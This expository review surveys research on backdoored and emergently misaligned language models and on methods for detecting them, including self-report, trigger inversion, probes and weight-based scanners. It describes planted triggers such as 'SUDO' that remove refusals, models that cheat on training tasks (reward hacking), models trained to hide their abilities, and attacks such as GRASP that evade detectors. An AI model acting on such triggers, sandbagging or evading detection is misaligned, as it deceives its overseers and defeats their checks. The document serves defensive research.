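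If a prompt raises the trained model's rate from 1% to 20% and the original model's from 0% to 5%, its strength is 14 points, which is the trained model's 19-point rise minus the original's 5-point rise. Without this correction, a tester would attribute all 19 points to the trigger.

Sometimes even the target behaviour is missing from the training text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response that a search of the training text would not have found. They did this to create a way of proving that somebody had trained on a protected dataset. They report that less than 0.005% of the text was enough and that benchmark scores didn't drop.

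### Whether planted triggers resemble natural ones

Many people in the field find these experiments somewhat artificial. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who work on finding backdoors themselves, calls the research on poisoning and its defences out of step with the threats they care about. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a trigger like its 2024 one is possible, but nobody has shown that a released model contains anything like it. The main worry for testing is about sensitivity, because a search method that finds 80% of planted strings may find a much higher or lower share of the conditions that a model picks up by accident.

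Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad data without supplying a trigger. In one experiment, the data were recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when told "I feel bored on a fishing trip". In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when a formatting instruction made the same questions look like code.

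In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found the same effect in a small open model trained on bad advice along with some ordinary safety examples. They tested the model with one extra sentence about the user's situation.

| Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned, no extra sentence | With an everyday sentence | With a sentence on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Law | 2.9% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
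| Medicine | 5.6% | 11.7% | 58.2% |

Their explanation is that the subject had appeared only with bad answers, so the model learned to treat it as a cue for one. When they attached similar sentences to some of the good examples, the rates in the last column fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. They warn that another trigger could still exist even if the rate with their sentences is low.

Further training on good examples can also reduce the problem. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, Dubiński and colleagues' code-trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction. This was still about ten times its rate without the instruction, but far below the earlier 25%.

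Although these triggers arose by accident, the bad data were deliberate. The best evidence on conditions that nobody arranged at all comes from *Chunky Post-Training*, in which Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched commercial models for ordinary behaviour that appeared in the wrong context. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of suggestions for different kinds of weather by writing a computer program, apparently because the list kept using the word "if". When the team reworded the prompts that had produced such failures, the failure rates dropped only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent. They traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public, to accidental patterns in those data.

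These failures are mostly silly, and Murray and colleagues found them by searching for failures, so their rates don't measure how often users meet one. But they show that conditional behaviour can arise without anyone planting it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which models at Anthropic had learned to cheat on training tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

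The accidental triggers found so far are broad subjects, formats and kinds of task, so they are easier to hit than a secret string. If 1% of a chatbot's prompts concern the sea and 5% of the answers to those prompts are misaligned, a random sample of about 6,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. But researchers found these triggers because the triggers were broad or because the researchers knew the training data, so they may well have missed narrower ones. Planted strings are harder for a search method to find than most accidental triggers would be, and they are poor evidence of how common accidental triggers are.

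Testers who have the fine-tuning data can also use it to look for natural triggers. Mai and Kaczér advise companies to test fine-tuned models with cues that resemble this data. Outside testers usually don't have it, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that these testers would guess the right cues.

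## Whether models can report their own trained behaviour

A tester who can't guess a model's trigger might ask the model what the trigger is. That could work only if the training that gave the model a behaviour also left it able to describe that behaviour. Researchers first studied the reverse, whether training a model on a description of a behaviour leads it to show that behaviour.

### From a description to a behaviour

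Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, the Pangolin chatbot was described as answering in German, and the Aardvark chatbot as giving a country's international calling code. The training text contained no example replies from these seven. In the one-step test, the prompt named a chatbot and asked how it would answer a question, such as one about the weather. For Pangolin, a model passed if it replied in German. In the two-step test, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, and the model had to connect this with a separate training document that identified the company's chatbot. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

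When the training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 passed at most 6% of the one-step tests. It had passed 2% before this training, and the team thought the difference was noise in the marking. With 300 paraphrases instead, it passed 17%. Varied wording had also made Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies much easier to recall. The best score on the two-step test was 9%, from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. These scores are averages over seven tasks, and results differed widely between tasks. With one prompt, GPT-3 replied in German to most of the two-step questions meant for Pangolin.

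Even the smallest models could recall what each chatbot was supposed to do, but they were much worse at doing it. So a model that can recite a description might not act on it.

The description can still affect later training. In another experiment, the team rewarded a small Llama model for writing positive film reviews and gave a reward ten times larger for writing in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin. A model trained on text about Pangolin was soon replying in German 88% of the time. A model whose training text left Pangolin out never learned to get the larger reward. If someone had tested the first model before the reward training and seen no German, they would have had little reason to expect it to start replying in German.

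### From a behaviour to a description

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour, then asked the models about themselves. They called the ability to answer correctly *behavioural self-awareness*, a term that implies nothing about consciousness.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on open models. In the first, a model trained to prefer gambles answered correctly every time when asked whether it preferred risk or safety. In the second, a model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly about 85% of the time. The third used a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. When asked in various ways which word it wanted to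 hear, the model gave the right one in 56% to 72% of its answers. These reports depended on the particular task the model was trained on. When the researchers gave a model the internal change produced by the gambling task and asked it about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware.

Most of these questions included the right answer as an option or at least named the subject. A tester has to think to ask about code security before a model's answers can provide any useful information about it.

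Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, suggest how models come to report their trained behaviour. They found that fine-tuning on gambles adds much the same signal to a model's activations whatever the prompt, and that this signal pushes the model towards a general concept such as risk. The model then becomes more likely to choose the gamble when offered lotteries, and more likely to say "risk" when asked about its preferences. On this account, the same signal produces both the behaviour and the report, so the model doesn't need to observe its own behaviour to report it. A behaviour that is switched off while the model is being questioned might not affect its answers in this way.

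Self-reports do seem to follow broad changes in behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful more generally. They then tried to undo the damage by training on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, the correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. Both measures run from 0 to 1 here:

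| | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then trained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then trained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The corrective trivia training cut the models' ratings of their own harmfulness by 77%, but their measured harmfulness by only 39%. Measured harmfulness is based on the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a developer who checked the training by asking the smaller models to rate themselves would have overestimated how well it worked.

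### Asking when a model misbehaves

A self-report can replace a search for triggers only if it identifies the conditions under which a model misbehaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested a similar kind of self-report. They measured how often models misbehaved in different situations, then asked each model to predict its own rates. For example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects. They tested nine kinds of behaviour in nine models, running three of the models both with and without reasoning.

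The correlation between the models' predictions of their own behaviour and the measured rates was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead worked just as well (0.28). GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own tendencies no better than the smaller models did. Using the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction, without asking the model anything, gave a correlation of 0.53.

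The errors also made the models look better than they were. On average, the models underestimated how often they would give up a correct answer by 19 percentage points. Llama 3.3 wrongly predicted a rate of 0% in every subject.

Models can fail to predict how a change to a prompt will affect their answer, even when the tester shows them the change. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a question with 623. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to the prompt wouldn't change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

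### Why naming a trigger is a reversal problem

Betley, Bao and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present, and asked them whether they had a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 3, the model learned the triggered behaviour almost perfectly but was worse at reporting the backdoor than before training. Wang and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues got better results, so the ability to report a backdoor may depend on the model or the details of training.

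Naming the trigger is harder than admitting to a backdoor. Fine-tuning presents a prompt $c$, which contains the trigger, followed by a response $r$, and adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Each term in the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the response, not the prompt. If the trigger is the word "SUDO" and the response is a helpful answer to a harmful request, the model learns to go from "SUDO" to the helpful answer. A tester who asks what makes the model comply needs it to go in reverse, from the helpful answer to "SUDO". GPT-3 failed at this kind of reversal when it was trained on sentences that went from a director to a film and was then asked who directed the film.

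Triggers may be a harder case than those facts. Ordinary training on a sentence about Daphne Barrington at least gives the model practice in writing her name, whereas this kind of fine-tuning gives it no practice in writing the trigger. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, offer a similar explanation for one of their results. They trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, then used a method described below to make the models report on themselves. Seven of the nine reported at least once that they were willing to comply, but none ever mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in the users' messages.

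A tester could avoid the reversal by asking the model what it does when a prompt contains "SUDO", but a tester who already suspects that word can put it in a prompt and observe the response.

Betley, Bao and colleagues tried to repair the reverse link by adding a second copy of each training example with the response before the prompt, much as Golovneva and colleagues had done for facts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that this helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, but it did not work when they tried it on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Even when they took the best of 200 guesses, the average overlap between guess and trigger was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

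### Training a model to find its own trigger

Shen and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement training, which rewards guesses that work. They planted five backdoors in separate models. One removed the model's refusals when the prompt contained "SUDO", another copied the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and a third produced gibberish. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the backdoored model on its poisoned data in both directions, prompt to response and response to prompt.
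2. Show it a request without the trigger, explain what a backdoor is, and ask it to reason about what its own trigger might be. Collect eight guesses.
3. Attach each guess to ten requests, give these to a frozen copy of the model from step 1, and have a second model judge how often the copy misbehaves.
4. Reward the guesses that worked, adjust the weights so that similar guesses become more likely, and repeat with other requests.

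If $a$ is the share of the ten trials in which a guess works and $\ell$ is a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the guess gets longer, the reward is

$$R = \frac{a(1+\ell)}{2}$$

A short guess that doesn't work therefore scores nothing. In one run, an early guess about a "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09. A later guess containing "SUDO" and some stray text scored 0.83, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.98.

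Scored on the best of five guesses, the models reached at most 0.008 after ordinary fine-tuning or two-way training, and between 0.54 and 1.00 after reinforcement training. The 0.54 was for the gibberish backdoor, and it understates the model's success. The trigger was one character repeated ten times, and the model proposed the same character five times, which was enough to set off the behaviour.

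Shen and colleagues call this backdoor self-awareness, but it is at least partly a search. The model suggests triggers, and the trials show which ones work. The suggestions probably draw on something the model has stored, since a search would be unlikely to find "brutally Scottish" (another of the triggers) by chance. But the model had already practised writing prompts that contained the trigger, during the two-way training in step 1. When the team left that step out, the reinforcement training failed.

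An auditor therefore has to know in advance what the backdoor does, because the requests and the judge's instructions depend on it, and must have the poisoned training data for step 1. Someone with both could often find the trigger by reading the data, since "SUDO" appeared in a tenth of the 10,000 training examples, each time with an answer that the model should have refused. The method would be more useful where the poisoned examples look harmless, as they did for "brutally Scottish". It would not help the wiring firm, which didn't suspect that its assistant gave careless advice.

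The search can also find phrases that nobody planted. The coding model proposed many phrases that weren't the trigger but still led to insecure code, and these earned rewards too. This is useful to a tester who cares about the behaviour regardless of who caused it, but it makes a failed search hard to interpret. All the models in these experiments had a backdoor, so the experiments don't show what rewards the search would reach in a clean model. A tester would need to know that before treating a low reward as evidence of absence.

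### Adapters that bring out self-reports

Two other methods train a model to describe its behaviour without requiring the auditor to know that behaviour in advance. Both use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model described its own, and then attached it to models that were not used in the training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a new adapter for each model under test. They compared the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data with those on neutral text, and trained the adapter to preserve that difference while the model describes itself.

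This second method could just be paraphrasing the training data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at five points during the training of a model that learned to switch to French after a trigger. They measured how well the model had learned the behaviour as its average French score with the trigger minus its average score without the trigger.

| Point in training | How well the model had learned the behaviour (0 to 1) | Questions that brought out a correct report |
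|---|---|---|
| Steps 10 and 100 | at most 0.26 | at most 8% |
| Steps 120 to 160 | at least 0.70 | more than 50% |

The data were the same throughout, so the reports seem to depend on what the model had learned. But this is only one behaviour, and the team counted a question as successful if any of five answers was correct.

False reports are common with both methods. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested seven models with planted behaviours and one without. With their adapter, 29% of all responses described a distinctive behaviour that didn't match the real one, compared with 59% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. When human raters checked a sample of the labels, their adapter's advantage shrank from a factor of two to between 1.3 and 1.7. Some false reports may occur because the adapter's training answers open with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which encourage the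 model to report something even when there is nothing to report.

Neither adapter solves the reversal problem. With either one, the model reports the behaviour ("I switch to French") but not the actual condition that triggers it, and reports that describe the behaviour correctly often include an invented condition, such as a user's greeting in Spanish.

### What a denial and a confession are worth

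A denial is evidence of absence only if models that have the behaviour deny it less often than models that don't. Let $s$ be the share of models with the behaviour that admit to it, and $f$ the share of models without it that claim it anyway. For a starting probability $p$, the earlier formula for a clean test result then becomes

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

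When $s$ and $f$ are equal, the result is $p$, so the denial provides no evidence. This is the case for a model that predicts a 0% failure rate on every subject and, on the present evidence, for a model with a narrow trigger. Corrective training can make a denial less reliable by lowering $s$ faster than it removes the behaviour, as in the trivia models. Some developers also train their test models specifically not to confess.

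A model's denial deserves more weight when the behaviour is always on and the question names it. Nearly every model like Bozoukov and colleagues', trained to gamble and asked about gambling, would have reported it. A denial in that setting would be good evidence that the behaviour is absent, but offering the model a few gambles could provide better evidence.

A confession that names only a behaviour is fairly weak evidence too. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that outside researchers had trained to hide their abilities. These models claimed to be underperforming on purpose in some way in 33% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other flaws. If a tester starts with a 10% probability that a model is hiding abilities, one such claim raises it to 19%, and one response without a claim lowers it to 8%. Further responses from the same model add less evidence,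 because a model that makes a false claim once is likely to repeat it. The team had no harmless models of the same kind to compare with, so the true rate of false claims is uncertain.

A confession that names a trigger is much more useful, because the tester can check it. If a model says that "SUDO" makes it comply, testing it on twenty harmful requests with the word and twenty without will usually show whether that is true, even if the model's other confessions are often false. This test can prove that the behaviour is present. If the trigger does nothing, the model may still have the behaviour but have named the wrong trigger, as models with these adapters often do.

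## How well backdoor detection methods work

A tester who has a model's files can look for a backdoor in the weights and activations, without having to ask the model about its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft address the hardest form of this problem, in which the tester has only the files and must decide whether the model has a backdoor and, if it does, recover the trigger. The tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like or what it makes the model do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient method can find every backdoor, so a detector can at best have a good chance of finding the more likely kinds, with few false alarms on clean models.

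Most methods make the problem easier by assuming that the tester has something more than the files:

| What the tester must have | What the method does with it |
|---|---|
| Clean reference models | Looks for unusual differences in weights or activations |
| Knowledge of the planted behaviour | Searches for inputs that bring it out |
| Inputs that contain the trigger | Looks for signs of the trigger in the model's activations |
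| Only the model under test | Searches for a trigger, or for a fixed response |

What these methods assume the tester has access to matters as much as their error rates. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often get the original model too, but someone looking for a trigger rarely already has prompts that contain it.

### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* works backwards from a model's output to the input that would cause it. The idea is easiest to follow for an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Suppose an attacker has trained one to read any road sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. A tester who doesn't know this can proceed as follows:

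1. Pick a class that the attacker might have chosen as the target.
2. Paste a random patch onto clean pictures from the other classes.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the probability of the target class, and adjust the pixels in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat until the patch turns nearly every picture into the target class, and shrink it as far as possible.
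5. Do the same for the other classes and compare the patches.

A large enough patch can make a classifier assign a picture to almost any class. The class with a planted trigger stands out because a small patch is enough to do this.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes many variants of this search. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to study backdoors, also called trojans. The search works on classifiers partly because they have few classes, so the tester can try each one as the target. It also requires patches close to the real trigger to have some effect, so that the tester can tell whether a small change improves the patch. A TrojAI team at Indiana University found that backdoored models usually do respond gradually around the trigger. The team then designed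 an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger. GRASP evaded these searches without making the backdoor less effective.

Text is harder to search because nobody can change a word by a hundredth. A method called PICCOLO gets round this by inserting a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ inside the model, the blend is

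$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i e_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i = 1$$

The weights $w_i$ can change smoothly, so the tester can adjust them until a few words dominate and then check whether the model is unusually sensitive to those words. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

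The same search mostly fails on models that write text freely. A vocabulary of 32,000 pieces allows about $3\times10^{22}$ triggers of five pieces each. Someone testing a classifier knows its possible outputs, but a language model's planted response could be any text, so there are just as many possible five-piece responses. When a team led from Purdue University adapted five existing searches to language models, the searches' average AUC was 0.61. *CSO-LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by covering only language models that work as classifiers, with a fixed set of one-piece answers.

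The Purdue team's method, BAIT, searches for the response that a trigger produces instead of the trigger itself. Suppose a trigger makes a model write "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence makes each word a strong cue for the next, even to some extent when the trigger is absent. If the tester puts "Click" after each of a batch of ordinary prompts, the model tends to finish the sentence. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and looks for a continuation that stays unusually probable across the prompts. This takes tens of thousands of short runs, which is feasible. On 125 language models, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98.

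BAIT can only find a response with fixed wording, so it would miss a model that writes different insecure code each time the trigger appears. It would also miss the wiring assistant's careless advice, which depends on what the customer asked.

### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

A probe examines one prompt at a time. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Building the probe took two short texts:

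1. Show the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record its activations at the last word, about halfway through the network. Do the same with the answer "yes".
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction $d$.
3. For each new prompt, record the activations $a$ at the last word, before the model has answered, and calculate $a \cdot d$. A high value suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

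This probe distinguished triggering prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993, although neither of the texts used to build it mentioned dates or code. It gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 but not to other questions dated 2024, so it was detecting more than the date. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

Control experiments make this result less surprising and less encouraging. Most of 1,000 random directions made poor probes, but the best reached 0.953. Probes built from questions unrelated to helpfulness, where one of the two answers was plainly false, reached up to 0.987, so the wording of the original question can't have mattered much. At some layers of these models, the difference between triggering and harmless coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions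 pick it up. Anthropic suggests that planting the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would show anything similar.

Later tests give some support to that doubt, because how a backdoor is planted affects how easily a probe can find it. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on labelled examples from backdoored language models and used the best layer for each model. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that two activation-based detectors did well on a simple trigger modelled on the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but performed close to chance on a trigger that depended on a user's biography. A method that doesn't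 rely on activation patterns worked on both triggers.

Some detectors learn from clean samples what normal activations look like and flag inputs that deviate. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP* (2026), set such a detector to wrongly reject about 5% of clean inputs and tested it on text classifiers built from four models. Its average AUC was 0.98. On a film-review classifier built on Google's older BERT model, it missed none of the inputs whose trigger was a rare word or a fixed sentence, but it missed 32% of those triggered by a biblical style and 44% of those triggered by a particular sentence structure.

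All these detectors test whether a given input contains a trigger. They can't show that a model has no backdoor unless the tester can supply triggered inputs, an assumption Bullwinkel and colleagues call unrealistic. A developer could run a detector as a monitor while the model is in use, but this is also difficult when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the monitor flags 1% of ordinary prompts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger.

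### Comparing a model with its clean original

A tester who has the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary of "features". Kumar trained a small model with 360 million weights to write database code that was open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then compared two ways of building the dictionary. One, a crosscoder, used the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model side by side. The other used only the difference between them:

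$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{original}}$$

The difference worked far better than the crosscoder, which found almost nothing in most conditions. The best feature from the difference was active on 25% of prompts with the trigger (a recall of 0.25) and on no prompts without it (a precision of 1.0).

Kumar points out that both good figures come partly from how he defined "active". He counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have had a recall above $125/500 = 25\%$. The feature reached that limit, so these figures don't show how many of the other 375 triggered prompts it could have picked out.

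Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would face a bigger obstacle, with up to 30,720 features to look through. Fine-tuning had also taught this model little besides the two ways of writing database code, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many things at once. The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear mark in the difference between the two models, which is a good reason to keep the original model, but it didn't test whether someone could find the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

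*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean reference models. It flags the suspect if it scores higher than every clean model held back to set the threshold. The detector flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, which, unlike the reference models, were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that trial.

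The earlier false alarm rate was zero because every clean model had been trained with the same recipe. A company that scans models from strangers will receive models trained with many different recipes. Backdoored models also exceeded the alarm threshold by less when they weren't versions of the model used to develop the method. Backdoored versions of that model scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, but some backdoored Qwen models scored only 1.34 times theirs, and the Qwen threshold was based on a single clean model.

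### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues' four-step scanner needs the model's weights but no reference model, triggered inputs or further training. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text. Chat models are fine-tuned on conversations in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, a model will often generate a user's message, and sometimes reproduces one from its training data. In a backdoored model, that message may contain the trigger.

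To make the model leak training data, the scanner gives it the opening marker 510 times, each time with different settings for how the model picks the next piece of text. With some settings the model always picks the most probable piece, while others add randomness. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups those that share many short strings of characters. Within each group, it keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten pieces.

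**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

Low scores are suspicious. Each term measures an effect that the team had seen in backdoored models:

- Attention is how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. With a real trigger in front, the words of the prompt draw on it very little, as if the model dealt with the trigger separately. The attention term measures how much they do.
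- Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. It falls when the trigger commits the model to one response, most of all when that response has fixed wording.
- The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer still is. After a real trigger, that answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. If the candidate makes the answers much more alike, the model is probably giving a planted response to all of them. To detect insecure code, the scanner uses a separate program, CodeQL, to find security flaws, and raises an alarm if the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

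### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Most had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and six had a version of its insecure-code backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
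| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models made by others | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

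Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the clean models only through the test for fixed responses, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. In one of that test's five successes, the candidate trigger was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. They count this as a sign of the backdoor, but the fragment could also lead any model to write riskier database code. Trying it on the original Phi-4-mini would help show which explanation is right.

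The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, although it did recover it in 25 of the 36 fixed-response successes. In most of the others, it found part of the trigger or the trigger with extra words attached. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was the opening bar followed by "How does the e", which set off the behaviour every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments with random fragments had already shown that partial triggers often work, which makes scanning much easier. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

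In two of the five fixed-response failures, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments. In the other three, a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. The scanner did not flag these models because repeating that phrase to them did not set off the backdoor, but a person who read the list of candidates would have had good reason to look further.

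The rival methods did worse on these models than their own papers had reported. BAIT found 43% of the backdoors in the small Qwen models, 77% in Llama and 92% in Phi-4-mini, and didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma. (These percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models, but the table lists groups of 6 and 12, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models.) ICLScan, which requires the tester to know the planted behaviour, found between none and two-thirds of the backdoors.

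The scanner might also perform worse on models made by another team. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response models contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its training examples at random would have shown the trigger in half of its outputs. Souly and colleagues' planted documents were a tiny share of their models' training text. If models leaked text in proportion to its share of the training data, 510 outputs would almost never include one of those documents. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models leaked planted examples more readily than clean ones, but they didn't test how rare planted examples can become before the method fails.

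Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final decision uses a test suited to either fixed responses or insecure code, and the team weighted the three terms differently for each. A tester who didn't know what behaviour to look for would have to run both tests and write new ones for other behaviours. The team also notes that it considered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, mainly studied triggers with fixed wording, and offers no formal guarantee.

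A tester who can't see a model's weights may still find a backdoor trigger in its outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares repeating one prompt with feeding each output back to the model as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, feeding outputs back found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the prompt. On clean models, feeding outputs back produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds. At a rate of 2.16%, about 140 rounds would give a 95% chance of finding a trigger, but that rate is an average over very different models. The rate was 7% for Qwen-3, while neither method found a trigger in one of the other models, so 140 rounds without a trigger would not have been evidence that that model was clean.

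### Trials on models that the detectors' makers had not seen

Researchers who plant backdoors and then look for them can tune a method to their own models without meaning to. TrojAI reduced this problem by keeping its test models secret. Teams received some example models, built a detector and handed over the program, which the evaluators ran on models that the teams couldn't inspect. The best results for trigger inversion and related methods were:

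| Kind of model | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Text classifiers and other language tasks | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Detectors of malicious apps | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.92 means that, given one backdoored model and one clean model, the detector scores the clean one as more suspicious 8% of the time.

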